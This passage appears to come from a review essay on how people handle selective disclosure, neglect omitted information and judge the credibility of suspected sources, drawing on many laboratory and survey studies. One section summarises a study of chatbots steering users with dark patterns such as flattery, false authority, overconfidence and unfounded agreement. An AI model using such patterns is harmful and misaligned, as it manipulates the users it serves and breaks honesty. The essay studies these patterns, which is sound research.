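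Finally, Enke added a one-sentence hint, in the instructions and on the screen, to pay attention to the numbers the computer didn't show. The hint lowered median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10 and average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30. This is good evidence that people had overlooked the missing numbers. It also suggests that neglect is easy to reduce, since one sentence reduced it this much. A reader who suspects a newspaper of leaving things out already has a similar hint, though a vaguer one, because she doesn't know what sort of fact it leaves out.

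### Knowing the rule and knowing only that there is one

In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) tested how much difference a vague warning makes. Each of 186 students in Valencia had a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red and the rest blue. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, putting each one back before drawing the next. It showed every red ball it drew, but showed each blue ball with a probability of only 10 per cent. The students then guessed how many red balls the urn held and said how confident they were. A correct guess in a randomly chosen round paid €10.

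The filter made red balls heavily overrepresented in the display. If the urn held 40 red balls, about 87 per cent of the balls on display would be red in the long run. Even with 10 red balls in the urn, slightly more than half of those on display would be red.

One group of 62 people knew the exact rule. A second knew that the computer drew five balls each time and hid some, but not how it chose which to hide. The third didn't know that any balls were hidden. Since the three kinds of urn were equally common, 60 was the right answer about a third of the time.

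| What participants knew | Guesses of 60 red balls | Average guess in the last round | Participants who won the €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact selection rule | 31.3% | 36.6 | 54.8% |
| That some balls stayed hidden | 53.1% | 51.0 | 46.8% |
| Nothing about hidden balls | 56.6% | 49.8 | 38.7% |

On average, people who knew the rule showed no neglect. Those given the vague warning most closely resemble readers who suspect a source, and their guesses were statistically indistinguishable from those of people given no warning. They were also as confident as the people who knew the rule, and their confidence grew over the rounds. Yet everyone knew that no urn held more than 60 red balls, and many saw displays that were almost entirely red.

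People's guesses are easier to defend than their confidence in them. Someone who doesn't know which colour the computer is hiding can't tell which way to adjust a guess, and López-Pérez and colleagues accept that a Bayesian with certain starting beliefs could guess the same way. But people should have been less confident when they saw a display that random drawing would hardly ever produce.

Their explanation also differs from Enke's. They suspect that some people think of the hidden balls, find that they can't calculate with an unknown rule, and ignore them. In support of this, the participants who did best on a test of reflective thinking followed the visible balls more closely than the others did. A newspaper reader might accept that every paper leaves things out and still read as if nothing were missing from today's story.

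The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on what happens when people know the rule, since Enke's participants also knew it and many still ignored the missing numbers. This is probably because the urn task was easier. Anyone who knows that the computer shows every red ball can count the red balls and subtract from five to find the number of blue ones. López-Pérez and colleagues expect neglect to return when the calculations are harder. Even in their task, people who knew the rule made the best possible guess only 57 per cent of the time, but their mistakes didn't push the average guess upwards. Newspaper readers rarely have an exact rule to work with, such as that a paper prints all the good news and a tenth of the bad.

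### When the source visibly says nothing

In both of those experiments, a computer withheld the information. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) instead tested people who could gain by withholding it. A sender learned a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess and the sender earned more for a higher one, and both knew this. According to the unravelling argument, only senders with a 1 should stay silent, and receivers should treat silence as a 1.

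In the main experiment, 324 participants each played 45 rounds. Senders stayed silent about 35 per cent of the time. They hid a 1 almost nine times out of ten, a 2 more than half the time, a 3 about a fifth of the time, and a 4 or 5 only rarely. Senders usually gained by hiding a 2, because receivers who saw no report guessed higher than 2 on average.

Some participants kept the same role throughout and others switched at random. After every round, one of the groups that switched learned the true number and how much they had earned.

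| After a silent sender | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average true number, all rounds | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess, all rounds | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average true number, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Average guess, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

Without feedback, receivers overestimated the hidden number by about half a point. Neither playing for ten times as much money nor seeing statistics on how often senders had reported each number made them noticeably more accurate. People who had hidden low numbers as senders still guessed too high as receivers when a sender stayed silent.

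Jin and colleagues' repeated feedback nearly eliminated the error by the last 15 rounds, whereas Enke's feedback did not reduce it. Practice may explain part of the difference, since Jin and colleagues gave feedback over 45 rounds and Enke gave it on six tasks. Jin and colleagues' participants could also improve just by learning that silence means a low number, without working out why.

These results support the view less than they first appear to. A receiver who ignored the sender's motives would respond to silence by guessing 3, the average of the numbers from 1 to 5. Without feedback, the right answer was about 1.8 and people guessed about 2.3, so on average they lowered their guess by roughly 60 per cent of the correct amount. As in Bonn, this average combines two kinds of people. Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each receiver was, and most were close to either completely naive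 or not naive at all.

The game also makes the omission unusually easy to see, because the receiver looks at a blank space where a number should be. Jin and colleagues mention a less obvious omission outside the laboratory, which Brown, Camerer and Lovallo studied. Film studios tend to withhold their weaker films from critics until release, and audiences don't fully realise that a film without early reviews is likely to be worse.

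### Learning only from those who went ahead

Selection can mislead people even when no one is trying to steer them. Someone deciding whether to open a restaurant can see the restaurants in town, but not the ones that cautious people decided against opening. In a 2018 model by the economist Philippe Jehiel, investors who learn only from projects that went ahead become overoptimistic. In *Everyday econometricians* (2023), Barron, Huck and Jehiel tested this model on 192 people in Berlin.

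In the game, a project succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. In the later rounds, investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40, so a project was worth investing in if its chance of success was above about 29 per cent. Each participant saw only one of the three dice. Someone who worked out the odds would invest only after seeing a 9 or a 10, because an 8 gives a 28 per cent chance of success.

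Participants could also consult a record of projects that two other players had backed, sorted by the number on the participant's own die. Each of those players had seen a different die and tended to invest when it showed a high number. Suppose they invested whenever it showed 6 or more. A participant whose own die shows a 6 has a 15 per cent chance of success, but 30 per cent of the recorded projects with a 6 would have succeeded. Every entry in the record is true, but the record leaves out the projects those players rejected, which makes a bad investment look just worthwhile. A person who trusted the record completely would invest on any number from 6 up, which is half the time, instead of the correct fifth of the time.

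In the last five rounds, participants who saw only the projects that others had backed invested 36 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent for a comparison group who saw all the projects. The gap is consistent with selection neglect. But it is much smaller than complete neglect would produce, and the comparison group also invested too often, which selection can't explain.

Barron and colleagues also replaced one player in each group with a robot that could see all three dice and invested only when the investment would succeed. The human players who learned from its record did worse, investing 42 per cent of the time. People who neglect selection can therefore be harmed by learning from someone with better judgement, because the record contains fewer failures. When everyone in a group looked at the same die, the investment rate fell to 29 per cent, about the same as the comparison group's.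 The others were now choosing investments based on a number the participant could also see, so the record no longer overstated her chances.

In a second experiment, with one-off decisions, an overwhelming majority of participants were classified as at least partly naive. Participants were less naive when the process behind the results was simpler, which fits Enke's findings about complexity.

### Steering that passes for help

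These laboratory games test selection neglect with numbers, dice and coloured balls. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to everyday life, how chatbots steer their users. They borrowed the term "dark patterns" from web design, where it describes layouts that trick or pressure people into choices they might not otherwise make. Chatbots steer people through the wording and tone of the conversation, whether or not their developers intended it.

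The researchers showed 34 people eleven invented conversations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily objected to false claims of authority, overconfidence, intrusive questions, unfounded agreement and signs of a commercial agenda. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or accepted them as ordinary help, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Most people resisted the patterns they recognised as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some of them because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining.

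The study had too few participants to show how common these reactions are. Seeing a neutral reply beside the manipulative one probably also made the steering easier to spot than it would be in normal use. The study is mainly useful here for showing what people react to. Participants noticed steering when something in the reply seemed out of place, and a true answer that merely leaves out an inconvenient fact may contain nothing that seems out of place.

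Research on websites suggests a similar pattern. Shi and colleagues describe work by Luguri and Strahilevitz in which subtle dark patterns more than doubled the share of people signing up for a dubious service, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash. This supports the claim that manipulation reduces trust mainly when people notice it, though layout tricks are only loosely comparable to omitting facts.

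### A source already under suspicion

None of the laboratory experiments directly measured trust in a source. Enke recorded estimates, Jin and colleagues recorded guesses and beliefs about the other player, and Barron and colleagues recorded investments. Participants in the Valencia experiment reported how confident they were, but only in their own guesses. The results are evidence of reliance rather than trust. One can reasonably infer from these experiments that hidden selection leaves trust unharmed, but they don't demonstrate it.

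In most of these studies, participants also had no one to suspect, because a computer chose what to show them by a fixed rule. When a speaker has an obvious interest, listeners have a reason to think about omissions and a good idea of which facts he would leave out. Receivers in Jin and colleagues' game had that advantage, and they made more than half of the correct adjustment for what was withheld.

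However, people who know a source's motive can still overlook what it left out. Barron and colleagues cite research by Koehler and Mercer on investment companies that advertise only their best-performing funds. Everyone knows that an advertisement is meant to sell something, but neither novice investors nor experts took the selection into account. They do worse than the receivers in the game, possibly because an advertisement has no blank space to show that other funds are missing.

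Suspicion probably helps most when readers know what kind of information is likely to be missing. Enke's hint worked on people who already knew the selection rule and needed only a reminder to use it. The warned group in Valencia knew that the computer was hiding something but not what, and went on guessing as if it were hiding nothing. Similarly, readers may find it easier to correct for a newspaper's bias if they know that it plays down crime or bad economic news than if they only feel that it is biased.

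Participants in these experiments could learn about the missing facts only by inference, whereas news readers may have seen an omitted fact in another paper or know the subject from their work. They will then notice the gap without inferring it. Neglect of omissions should therefore be strongest on unfamiliar subjects and weakest where readers have other sources or strong interests.

Most of these tasks also let participants act on a suspicion only by adjusting an estimate. Outside the laboratory, correcting a particular conclusion is hard, and it is easier for a suspicious reader to believe the source less about everything, including the true and useful things it reports.

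## The view that suspicion costs even an accurate source its credibility

According to this view, people who suspect a source of steering them trust even its true and useful reports too little. There is good evidence that suspicion lowers a source's credibility, even when people consider the source honest and well informed. It is much harder to show that people reduce their trust too much, because Bayes' rule also implies some reduction.

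### Not knowing and not telling

In her master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, the psychologist Wendy Wood (1978) describes an experiment she ran with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken. Participants learned about a small town in the American West where the main company's waste threatened a river. The company could change its methods drastically and risk financial trouble, or change them gradually and risk polluting the river for good. The description left participants neutral. They then received part of a speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who always took the environmental side.

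Eagly, Wood and Chaiken varied what participants knew about the lawyer's past and his audience. He had previously been tied either to industry or to environmental interests, and he was speaking either to company workers or to a crowd of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

An environmentalist past suggested a knowledge bias, meaning that the speaker's understanding of the facts is skewed, perhaps by his background or because he has seen only part of the evidence. Speaking to an environmentalist crowd suggested a reporting bias, meaning that the speaker may know the facts but isn't willing to report them accurately. Wanting to please an audience or being extremely polite can cause a reporting bias.

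When the speech fitted the lawyer's past, participants thought he was sincere but believed his old loyalties shaped his view of the issue. He was less persuasive than a lawyer with an industrial past who took the same side. When the speech fitted the crowd's wishes, participants thought he was insincere, considered his position less valid and found him unpersuasive.

Reporting bias is the closest match in this older research to selective disclosure, because a selective source knows the inconvenient facts and withholds them. A source with a knowledge bias may be passing on everything it knows. Better information would help that source, but it would give a selective source more facts to withhold.

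The experiment is only a partial match for selective disclosure, because the lawyer was stating an opinion and participants doubted that he held it. The facts in an accurate but selective newspaper are true whatever its editors think. A reader who distrusted the newspaper for the same reason would be applying a doubt about sincerity to statements that don't depend on it. The experiment shows how people respond to suspected pandering, but they may respond differently to suspected omissions.

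Wood relates the results to two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. If a speaker's background or audience could explain what he says, listeners become less sure that the facts explain it, which Kelley called discounting. If he says something despite his background or audience, listeners become more confident that the facts compelled him to say it, which Kelley called augmentation.

Augmentation, the bonus a speaker gets for saying something unexpected, makes it easy to overestimate how much suspicion harms a speaker. Most of the earlier studies that Wood cites compared speakers who said what listeners expected with speakers who said the opposite, so the difference between them combines a penalty for the expected message with a bonus for the unexpected one. A 1968 study by Koeske and Crano also included a speaker about whom listeners had no expectations. Compared with him, the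 speaker who said what listeners expected lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive.

### Honest, expert and still less credible

Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, suggest that some earlier researchers had conflated perceived bias, the belief that a source has a skewed view, with perceived dishonesty. In one of their experiments, people read about an aid worker taking part in a decision about an Ebola outbreak. Some read a version in which his past gave them a reason to think he was biased. These readers still considered him honest and expert, but found him less credible.

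Across three studies, Wallace and colleagues found that perceived bias could reduce credibility and persuasion beyond any effects of seeming dishonest, inexpert or unlikeable. An accurate source could therefore convince people that it is honest and competent, the two qualities in Hovland's account of credibility, and still lose credibility because they think its view is skewed.

Readers who suspect a newspaper of omitting facts may blame either bias or dishonesty. One reader may think its reporters don't consider crime figures important, while another thinks they are hiding the figures. Similarly, Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) argue in *Consuming Information from Sources Perceived as Biased versus Untrustworthy* that consumers who suspect an advertiser of an ulterior motive may think it is lying, or only that it sees its own product too favourably. Both suspicions make an advertisement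 less persuasive, so you can't tell from a fall in persuasion alone which one the consumer has.

The difference between bias and dishonesty matters when a source changes its position. In a 2020 paper on "flip-flopping", Wallace, Wegener and Petty found that when a biased source switches position, it surprises people and its new message becomes more persuasive. A dishonest source doesn't gain this advantage, because people already expect it to say whatever suits it.

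An example with invented numbers shows why this makes sense. Suppose aid can go to the north or the south of a country, and each is equally likely to need it more. Three speakers recommend where to send it. A neutral speaker names the needier region 80 per cent of the time. A biased speaker favours the north, recommending it 95 per cent of the time when the north is needier and 50 per cent of the time when the south is. A dishonest speaker recommends whichever region suits him that day, and what suits him is unrelated to need.

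| Speaker | Chance he says "north" if the north is needier | Chance he says "north" if the south is needier | Belief that the north is needier after he says "north" | Belief that the south is needier after he says "south" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Biased towards the north | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Dishonest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A speaker biased toward the north deserves less belief than a neutral one when he recommends the north, but more when he recommends the south. A dishonest speaker deserves no belief either way if listeners don't know who is paying him. If they knew it was the north, his recommendation of the south would also be worth hearing. So people who think a newspaper is dishonest, but don't know which side it favors, have the least reason to listen when it prints something unexpected.

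According to Petty, Fleming and colleagues, people trust a speaker more for arguing against his or her own interest. When a speaker instead argues against the interest of his or her group, people are surprised and examine the argument more closely, which helps the speaker only if the argument is good.

### Distrust of journalists who correct false claims

Journalists can also attract suspicion by accurately reporting that someone else is wrong. In *Whose Pants Are on Fire?*, Stein and Meyersohn (2024) tested how people respond to fact-checks, articles that investigate whether a public claim is true. Participants in their first experiment rated how likely eight political or economic claims were to be true, on a scale from 1 to 9. They then read a real fact-check that confirmed or refuted one of the claims. One false claim was that congressional salaries had risen 231 per cent in 30 years.

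Stein and Meyersohn report the main figures in *Readers are more suspicious of journalists providing corrections than journalists providing confirmations* (2024), an article that Nieman Lab republished from The Conversation. About 22 per cent of people who read a correction strongly distrusted the journalist, compared with about 10 per cent of those who read a confirmation. Overall, though, participants were fairly trusting.

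In the second experiment, people read reports on marketing claims, such as whether a company's cooking tips saved time. They again distrusted journalists more when the journalists corrected a claim. Dolan (2024), in *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation*, notes that these articles had no fact-check label, so a dislike of fact-checking as a genre is unlikely to explain the result. In both experiments, people thought journalists who corrected claims were more likely to be lying and to have ulterior motives.

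Participants also found corrections more surprising, wanted more evidence for them and thought they were more exploitative. Stein and Meyersohn attribute the distrust to a social expectation that people should not be negative. Pointing out someone's mistake goes against that expectation and makes others wonder about the corrector's motives. The extra distrust appeared among both liberals and conservatives, though conservatives were more distrustful overall.

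The corrections worked despite the distrust. According to Dolan, even when the article changed people's minds about the claim, they distrusted the journalist more for writing it.

Because the experiments used real articles, the false claims and the true ones had to be different claims, so the corrections and confirmations may have differed in more than their verdicts. The same pattern appeared with both politics and products, which makes it less likely that the choice of topic produced it. Participants also found the claims plausible at first, and Stein expects little resentment when journalists debunk something that people already firmly reject.

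The fact-checkers in Stein and Meyersohn's experiments were correcting other people's mistakes rather than their own. News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023) describes an experiment in which people read corrections of a news outlet's false tweet that a Canadian had become an ISIS executioner. The corrections made people's beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet's reporting, whether the outlet or a third party posted them. That loss of trust is easier to justify than distrust of the fact-checkers, because readers had just learned that the outlet had got something wrong.

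### How people respond when they notice persuasion

In marketing research, *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) offers an explanation of why people respond differently to an attempt to persuade them once they notice it. It starts from the observation that people have beliefs about what persuaders want, what tactics they use, how well those tactics work and how to cope with them. According to Nielsen, Bellger and Siems, Wright had earlier called part of this knowledge the "schemer schema". People gain it partly by practice, since everyone is sometimes the persuader and sometimes the target.

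In the used-car example, a buyer who hears that the car started in the cold learns something about the car. If she suspects the seller mentioned this to keep her from asking about breakdowns, she also takes the remark as evidence about him. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. She can then consider whether the tactic is likely to work on her and whether it is fair, and revise her opinion of both the car and the seller.

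The remark is as true after the change as before it, so an accurate source can lose credibility without becoming less accurate. Nielsen and colleagues apply the model to "washing", as when a company advertises its good deeds to look greener than it is. They argue that once customers suspect washing, the messages start to harm the company instead of helping it. If they are right, a company that does some real good might benefit from saying less about it.

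The model also helps explain why people who overlook omissions in one setting can be very suspicious in another. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of notes on the marketing literature, summarises work by Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that whether people infer a persuasive motive depends on how readily it comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. Enke's participants likewise overlooked missing numbers more often when the visible ones were harder to process. A busy reader may therefore miss an omission, then become suspicious of the whole newspaper when a friend mentions who owns it.

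But noticing a motive does not always make people resist. A Macmillan social psychology textbook gives the example of Dennis Haysbert, an actor in advertisements for the insurer Allstate. Viewers know that the company pays him and have no reason to think he is an expert on insurance, yet he is an effective spokesman because he seems likeable and straightforward. The same textbook reports a 1979 finding by Petty and Cacioppo that people are harder to convince when they know in advance that someone intends to persuade them. Friestad and Wright's model allows for both results because it covers the different ways people cope with persuasion, including going along with it. This also makes it a weak guide to how much credibility a source will lose.

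The model comes from the study of advertising and sales, though researchers have since used it in many fields, as Isaac and Calder (2025) describe in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*. Shoppers know that a seller wants their money, but news readers often disagree about whether a newspaper is trying to persuade them, and if so, of what.

### Lower credibility may be the right response

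The main objection to this view is that people may be right to trust a suspected source less. In the aid example, a listener who learns that a speaker is fond of the north should lower their confidence in his recommendation from 0.80 to 0.66. Participants who thought less of the biased aid worker may have reasoned the same way, as may those who were less convinced by a lawyer telling his audience what it wanted to hear.

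Most of the experiments above can't show whether people discount a suspected source by the right amount, because they measured how credible or trustworthy a speaker seemed. Nobody can work out how sincere a lawyer really is on a scale from 1 to 15, so a drop of two points might be too large, too small or about right. The experiments do show that suspicion lowers credibility, but people who think the discounting is correct predict that too.

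Some evidence suggests that people combine sources and content sensibly. In two experiments, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) found that an argument's source and content have a multiplicative effect on how convincing it is, as a Bayesian account predicts. Suppose a strong argument from a fully reliable source would raise someone's confidence by 30 points and a weak one by 10. With a source that deserves half the weight, the increases would be 15 and 5, so doubts about the source weaken the strong argument more. But people who gave that source only a quarter of the weight would show the same multiplicative pattern, so the result doesn't show that people discount by the right amount.

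Initial distrust may also be a cautious starting point that people revise. In *Facts Over Partisanship*, a study of how people learn about partisan sources, participants at first relied more on information from their own side. With experience, supporters of both sides came to rely more on the sources that proved reliable, regardless of side. Paying people for accuracy made no difference, which suggests that they already wanted to be right. Learning from experience is harder when the problem is omission, because readers may never find out what a newspaper left out.

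The fact-check experiments are harder to reconcile with correct discounting. People who believe a claim have some reason to doubt a journalist who calls it false, and Collins and colleagues found similar doubt about sources of unexpected statements in general. But the extra distrust also appeared among people who already suspected the claim was false. A journalist who confirms their suspicion should, if anything, seem more reliable to them.

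Even so, the distrust might be partly reasonable. A debunking article may attract more readers than a confirmation, which gives journalists a motive to write one even when the evidence is weak. Readers who believe this should be warier of corrections. To find out whether they are too wary, researchers would need to know how much more often corrections are wrong than confirmations.

Several of the experiments in earlier sections have a right answer to compare people's judgments with, and most of their participants were too trusting. In Schulz and colleagues' alien news experiment, people discounted the slanted station much less than they should have. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, receivers were too generous to silent senders. These results count against the idea that people always overreact to suspicion. They don't rule out overreaction in ordinary life, because participants were judging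 panels and numbers and had no history of feeling manipulated by the source.

A fall in a source's credibility rating may also matter less than it seems. In *When Do Sources Persuade?* (2022), researchers raised trust in an invented source for up to ten days, then tested how persuasive opinion pieces were under its name. The extra trust made the pieces somewhat more persuasive on more partisan topics but not on a less politicised one. If a large rise in trust changes beliefs this unevenly, a fall might too.

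### An experiment that could measure excessive distrust

A better test would ask people for a probability that the experimenters can calculate, as in the product example from the discussion of Bayes' rule. Participants would know all the probabilities, and they would know that the source has three test results and can't invent any. The experimenters would tell each group something different about how the source chooses which results to show.

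| What participants know about the source | What they see | Right belief that the product is good |
|---|---|---|
| A computer picks one result at random, and the source earns nothing from sales | One favourable result | 0.70 |
| A computer picks one result at random, but the source earns money from sales | One favourable result | 0.70 |
| The source is equally likely to pick at random or to show a favourable result whenever it has one | One favourable result | 0.64 |
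| The source shows a favourable result whenever it has one | One favourable result | 0.60 |
| The source chose selectively for an earlier product but must now show everything | Two favourable results and one unfavourable | 0.70 |

The first two rows separate a suspicious motive from actual selection. The source that profits from sales has a reason to steer people but no way to do so, so its report deserves as much weight as the other source's. If people answer 0.66 on average for the source without a motive and 0.58 for the source with one, the 0.08 difference is excessive distrust.

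The source without a motive is also needed to check people's arithmetic. Participants may answer too low simply because they are reluctant to move far from 0.50, and an experimenter could mistake this for suspicion. For each suspected source, another group should therefore solve a problem with the same probabilities but with coloured balls instead of a source. Only the shortfall beyond that group's would count as distrust.

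The last row tests whether a bad reputation carries over to complete reports. Participants see all three results, so the source can't be hiding any and its past should make no difference. If they answer lower than others who see the same results from a source with a clean record, they are discounting complete information because of earlier omissions. This would be the clearest sign of the distrust this view describes.

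The experimenters should also ask participants whether each reported result occurred. Because the source can't forge results, anyone who doubts one is disbelieving a fact rather than only discounting a conclusion. The experimenters should look at individual answers as well as averages, since an average close to 0.64 could come from a mix of people who ignore the selection and people who ignore the source.

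The products would have to be ones participants have no feelings about. If the source reported on a tax policy or a politician instead, people might give low answers because they disliked the conclusion, and the experimenters would mistake this for suspicion.

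## The view that trust follows agreement more than accuracy

The fourth view is that readers suspect selection mainly in sources that contradict them. They assume a newspaper is giving them the full picture when it confirms what they believe, but suspect it of trying to steer them when it prints an unwelcome fact. If so, accuracy does little to earn the trust of people who disagree with a source, or to keep the trust of other readers once it tells them something they dislike.

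Trust in news divides along party lines. Ad Fontes Media (2025), a company that rates news outlets, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 47 per cent of Democrats but only 16 per cent of Republicans trusted the Associated Press, a news agency. For the right-wing site Breitbart, the figures were 1 and 10 per cent. But these figures don't show why trust differs. People on each side may simply dislike being contradicted, or they may have what they consider good evidence that an outlet is unreliable.

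### One broadcast, two opposite biases

A better test is to show both sides the same report. In September 1982, after Israeli troops moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it. Sixty-eight described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. The students rated the coverage from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair.

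| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall treatment of Israel | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Researchers call this the hostile media effect, in which opposed partisans each see the same coverage as biased against their own side. Scores of later experiments and surveys have found it on other subjects. The students complained partly about selection. Each side thought the editors, given everything they could have used, had made a stronger case for the other side. Each also guessed that the editors personally held views opposed to its own.

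Vallone and colleagues found evidence of two mechanisms behind partisans' perceptions of bias. In the first, partisans agree about what a report contains but compare it with different views of the truth. Someone who thinks nine tenths of the evidence favours her side will feel that an evenly balanced report has left out most of her side's evidence. In the second, partisans notice or remember different content, which would explain why the two groups disagreed so widely about how many references were favourable. The groups still differed over bias after the researchers controlled statistically for what each participant thought the programmes contained, which is evidence for the first mechanism as well.

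Students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side, perhaps because they knew of more facts that the programmes had left out. This fits the earlier suggestion that people notice omissions most on subjects they know well, but it also means that they notice the ones that hurt their own side. Knowledge and emotional involvement were closely correlated in this group, so the study can't fully separate their effects.

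Nobody measured how fair the programmes were, so one side's complaint may have been closer to the truth. The neutral students' answers resembled those of the pro-Israeli group, although the better-informed neutrals fell about midway between the two sides. The students rated slant and balance, so they may still have believed every fact in the broadcasts.

The effect seems to occur only when people have strong feelings. When the same researchers surveyed 160 registered voters just before the 1980 presidential election, 66 per cent said the media had been fair. Among those who saw a bias, 89 per cent thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Carter and Reagan to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. By then, however, few of these participants cared much about either man.

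Distrust of the source also matters. *Explicating the Hostile Media Perception*, a dissertation with three experiments on taxing sugary drinks and requiring a vaccine, describes earlier work in which partisans saw bias in a neutral article when they thought a journalist had written it, but not when they thought a college student had. The dissertation concludes that distrust of a source may be necessary for people to see such bias but isn't sufficient, since its influence varied with the topic, the side people took and how extreme their views were.

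### Trusting whoever matches one's own impressions

*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows mathematically that people can see hostile bias even when they are only trying to find out the truth. Partisans might also see it because they want to protect their beliefs.

Their model follows a reader through a long series of political issues, such as how well masks stop a disease or how much fraud there was in an election. A right-leaning source might play down evidence that masks work, for instance. The reader never learns the true answer to any of these questions, so she has to judge sources in another way:

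1. On each issue she forms a rough impression of her own, perhaps from whether friends who wore masks fell ill.
2. She reads what a source reports and, over many issues, notices how closely its reports match her impressions.
3. She knows that her impressions are unreliable, so she expects even a perfect source to match them only loosely. A modest match therefore counts strongly in a source's favour.
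4. Her impressions lean slightly to one side, but she believes they don't. When a source leans the same way, she mistakes the shared lean for evidence that the source is reliable.

In the long run, her trust in a source follows this formula:

trust = informativeness + (her lean / her reliability) × the source's slant

All these quantities are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Informativeness is the correlation between a source's reports and the truth. Gentzkow and colleagues call this accuracy, but a source that omits inconvenient facts could have low informativeness even if all its statements were true.

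Suppose the reader's impressions correlate at 0.2 with the truth and 0.1 with the conservative position, while the truth favours neither side. She compares three sources. Positive slants are conservative and negative ones are liberal.

| Source | Informativeness | Slant | Match with her impressions | Her trust | Slant she perceives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.60 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.60 | −0.35 |
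| Conservative | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Liberal | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.75 |

The conservative source is less informative than the neutral one, but she trusts it more because it matches her impressions slightly better (0.14 versus 0.12). Her trust in a source is its match divided by 0.20, the score she expects even a perfect source to get. She trusts the liberal source only a seventh as much as the conservative one, although the two are equally informative.

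The last column reproduces the hostile media effect. Her impressions tend to agree with conservatives, so she concludes that the truth usually does too. As a result, an even-handed source seems to her to lean left, and the conservative source seems only half as slanted as it is.

Better judgement would protect her. If her own impressions had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth and the same small lean, her trust in the conservative source would fall to 0.52, and she would prefer the neutral one. Reading sources from both sides is less dependable. In the model, doing so sometimes reduces disagreement, but it can also leave disagreement unchanged or increase it.

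The reader has to trust something fully, even if so much faith in her own impressions may seem foolish. Gentzkow and colleagues show that someone who fully trusts nothing could never work out which sources are reliable. Instead of her own reasoning, the reader could fully trust her mother, the Bible or what scientists say.

The model doesn't rule out motives, because the reader's small initial lean has to come from somewhere. It could come from wishful thinking, or from something innocent, such as having gone to a good public school, which makes the benefits of teachers' unions easier to think of than their costs. In the model, a small lean of either kind can grow into a large difference in trust when people never find out who was right. This reader never gets feedback, unlike the participants in Schulz and colleagues' first experiment.

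### Paying people to seem truthful

If people put more trust in messages that fit their views, a source that wants to seem honest has a reason to send them such messages even when they are false. Thaler (2023) tested this in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* with 750 American social media users, half of them Democrats or Democratic-leaning and half Republicans. In each round, a sender learned the answer to a factual question, such as whether undocumented immigrants in Texas had a higher or lower rate of violent felonies than US citizens. The sender then told a receiver either the true answer or the false one, and the receiver estimated how likely the message was to be true.

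In Thaler's experiment, some senders earned more when receivers rated their messages as likely to be true. Senders without this reward sent false messages about 21 per cent of the time, and the reward raised that share by 7.3 percentage points. Rewarded senders were especially likely to send a falsehood when it suited the receiver's party, even after Thaler controlled for what the receiver already believed about the question. Unrewarded senders paid no attention to the receiver's party.

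Receivers knew whether their sender would be rewarded for a high rating, but they rated rewarded and unrewarded senders as equally truthful.

These results are better evidence of what senders expect than of how audiences respond. When rewarded senders predicted how receivers with no prior opinion would rate messages, they expected a gap of 30 points between good and bad news for the receiver's party. Receivers did favour messages that suited their party, but on average senders overestimated how much. Senders also had to choose between the truth and a falsehood. If they had been given several true facts, they could have pleased receivers by selecting the agreeable ones, and might have felt less guilty about it.

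### What readers want from a newsletter

People's choices about what to read are another test of how much they value accuracy. In *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2021) offered US Democrats a newsletter about an economic relief plan and told some of them that its content was fact-checked. When the stories came from an outlet on their own side, fact-checking made the newsletter seem more accurate but had little effect on overall demand. Moderate Democrats wanted the newsletter more when it was fact-checked, while those with strong views wanted it less.

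That last result is hard to explain if readers care only about accuracy. But Chopra and colleagues also found that fact-checking raised demand among all Democrats when the stories came from an outlet that didn't share their politics. Evidence of accuracy therefore helped most with the outlets for which this view predicts it should help least.

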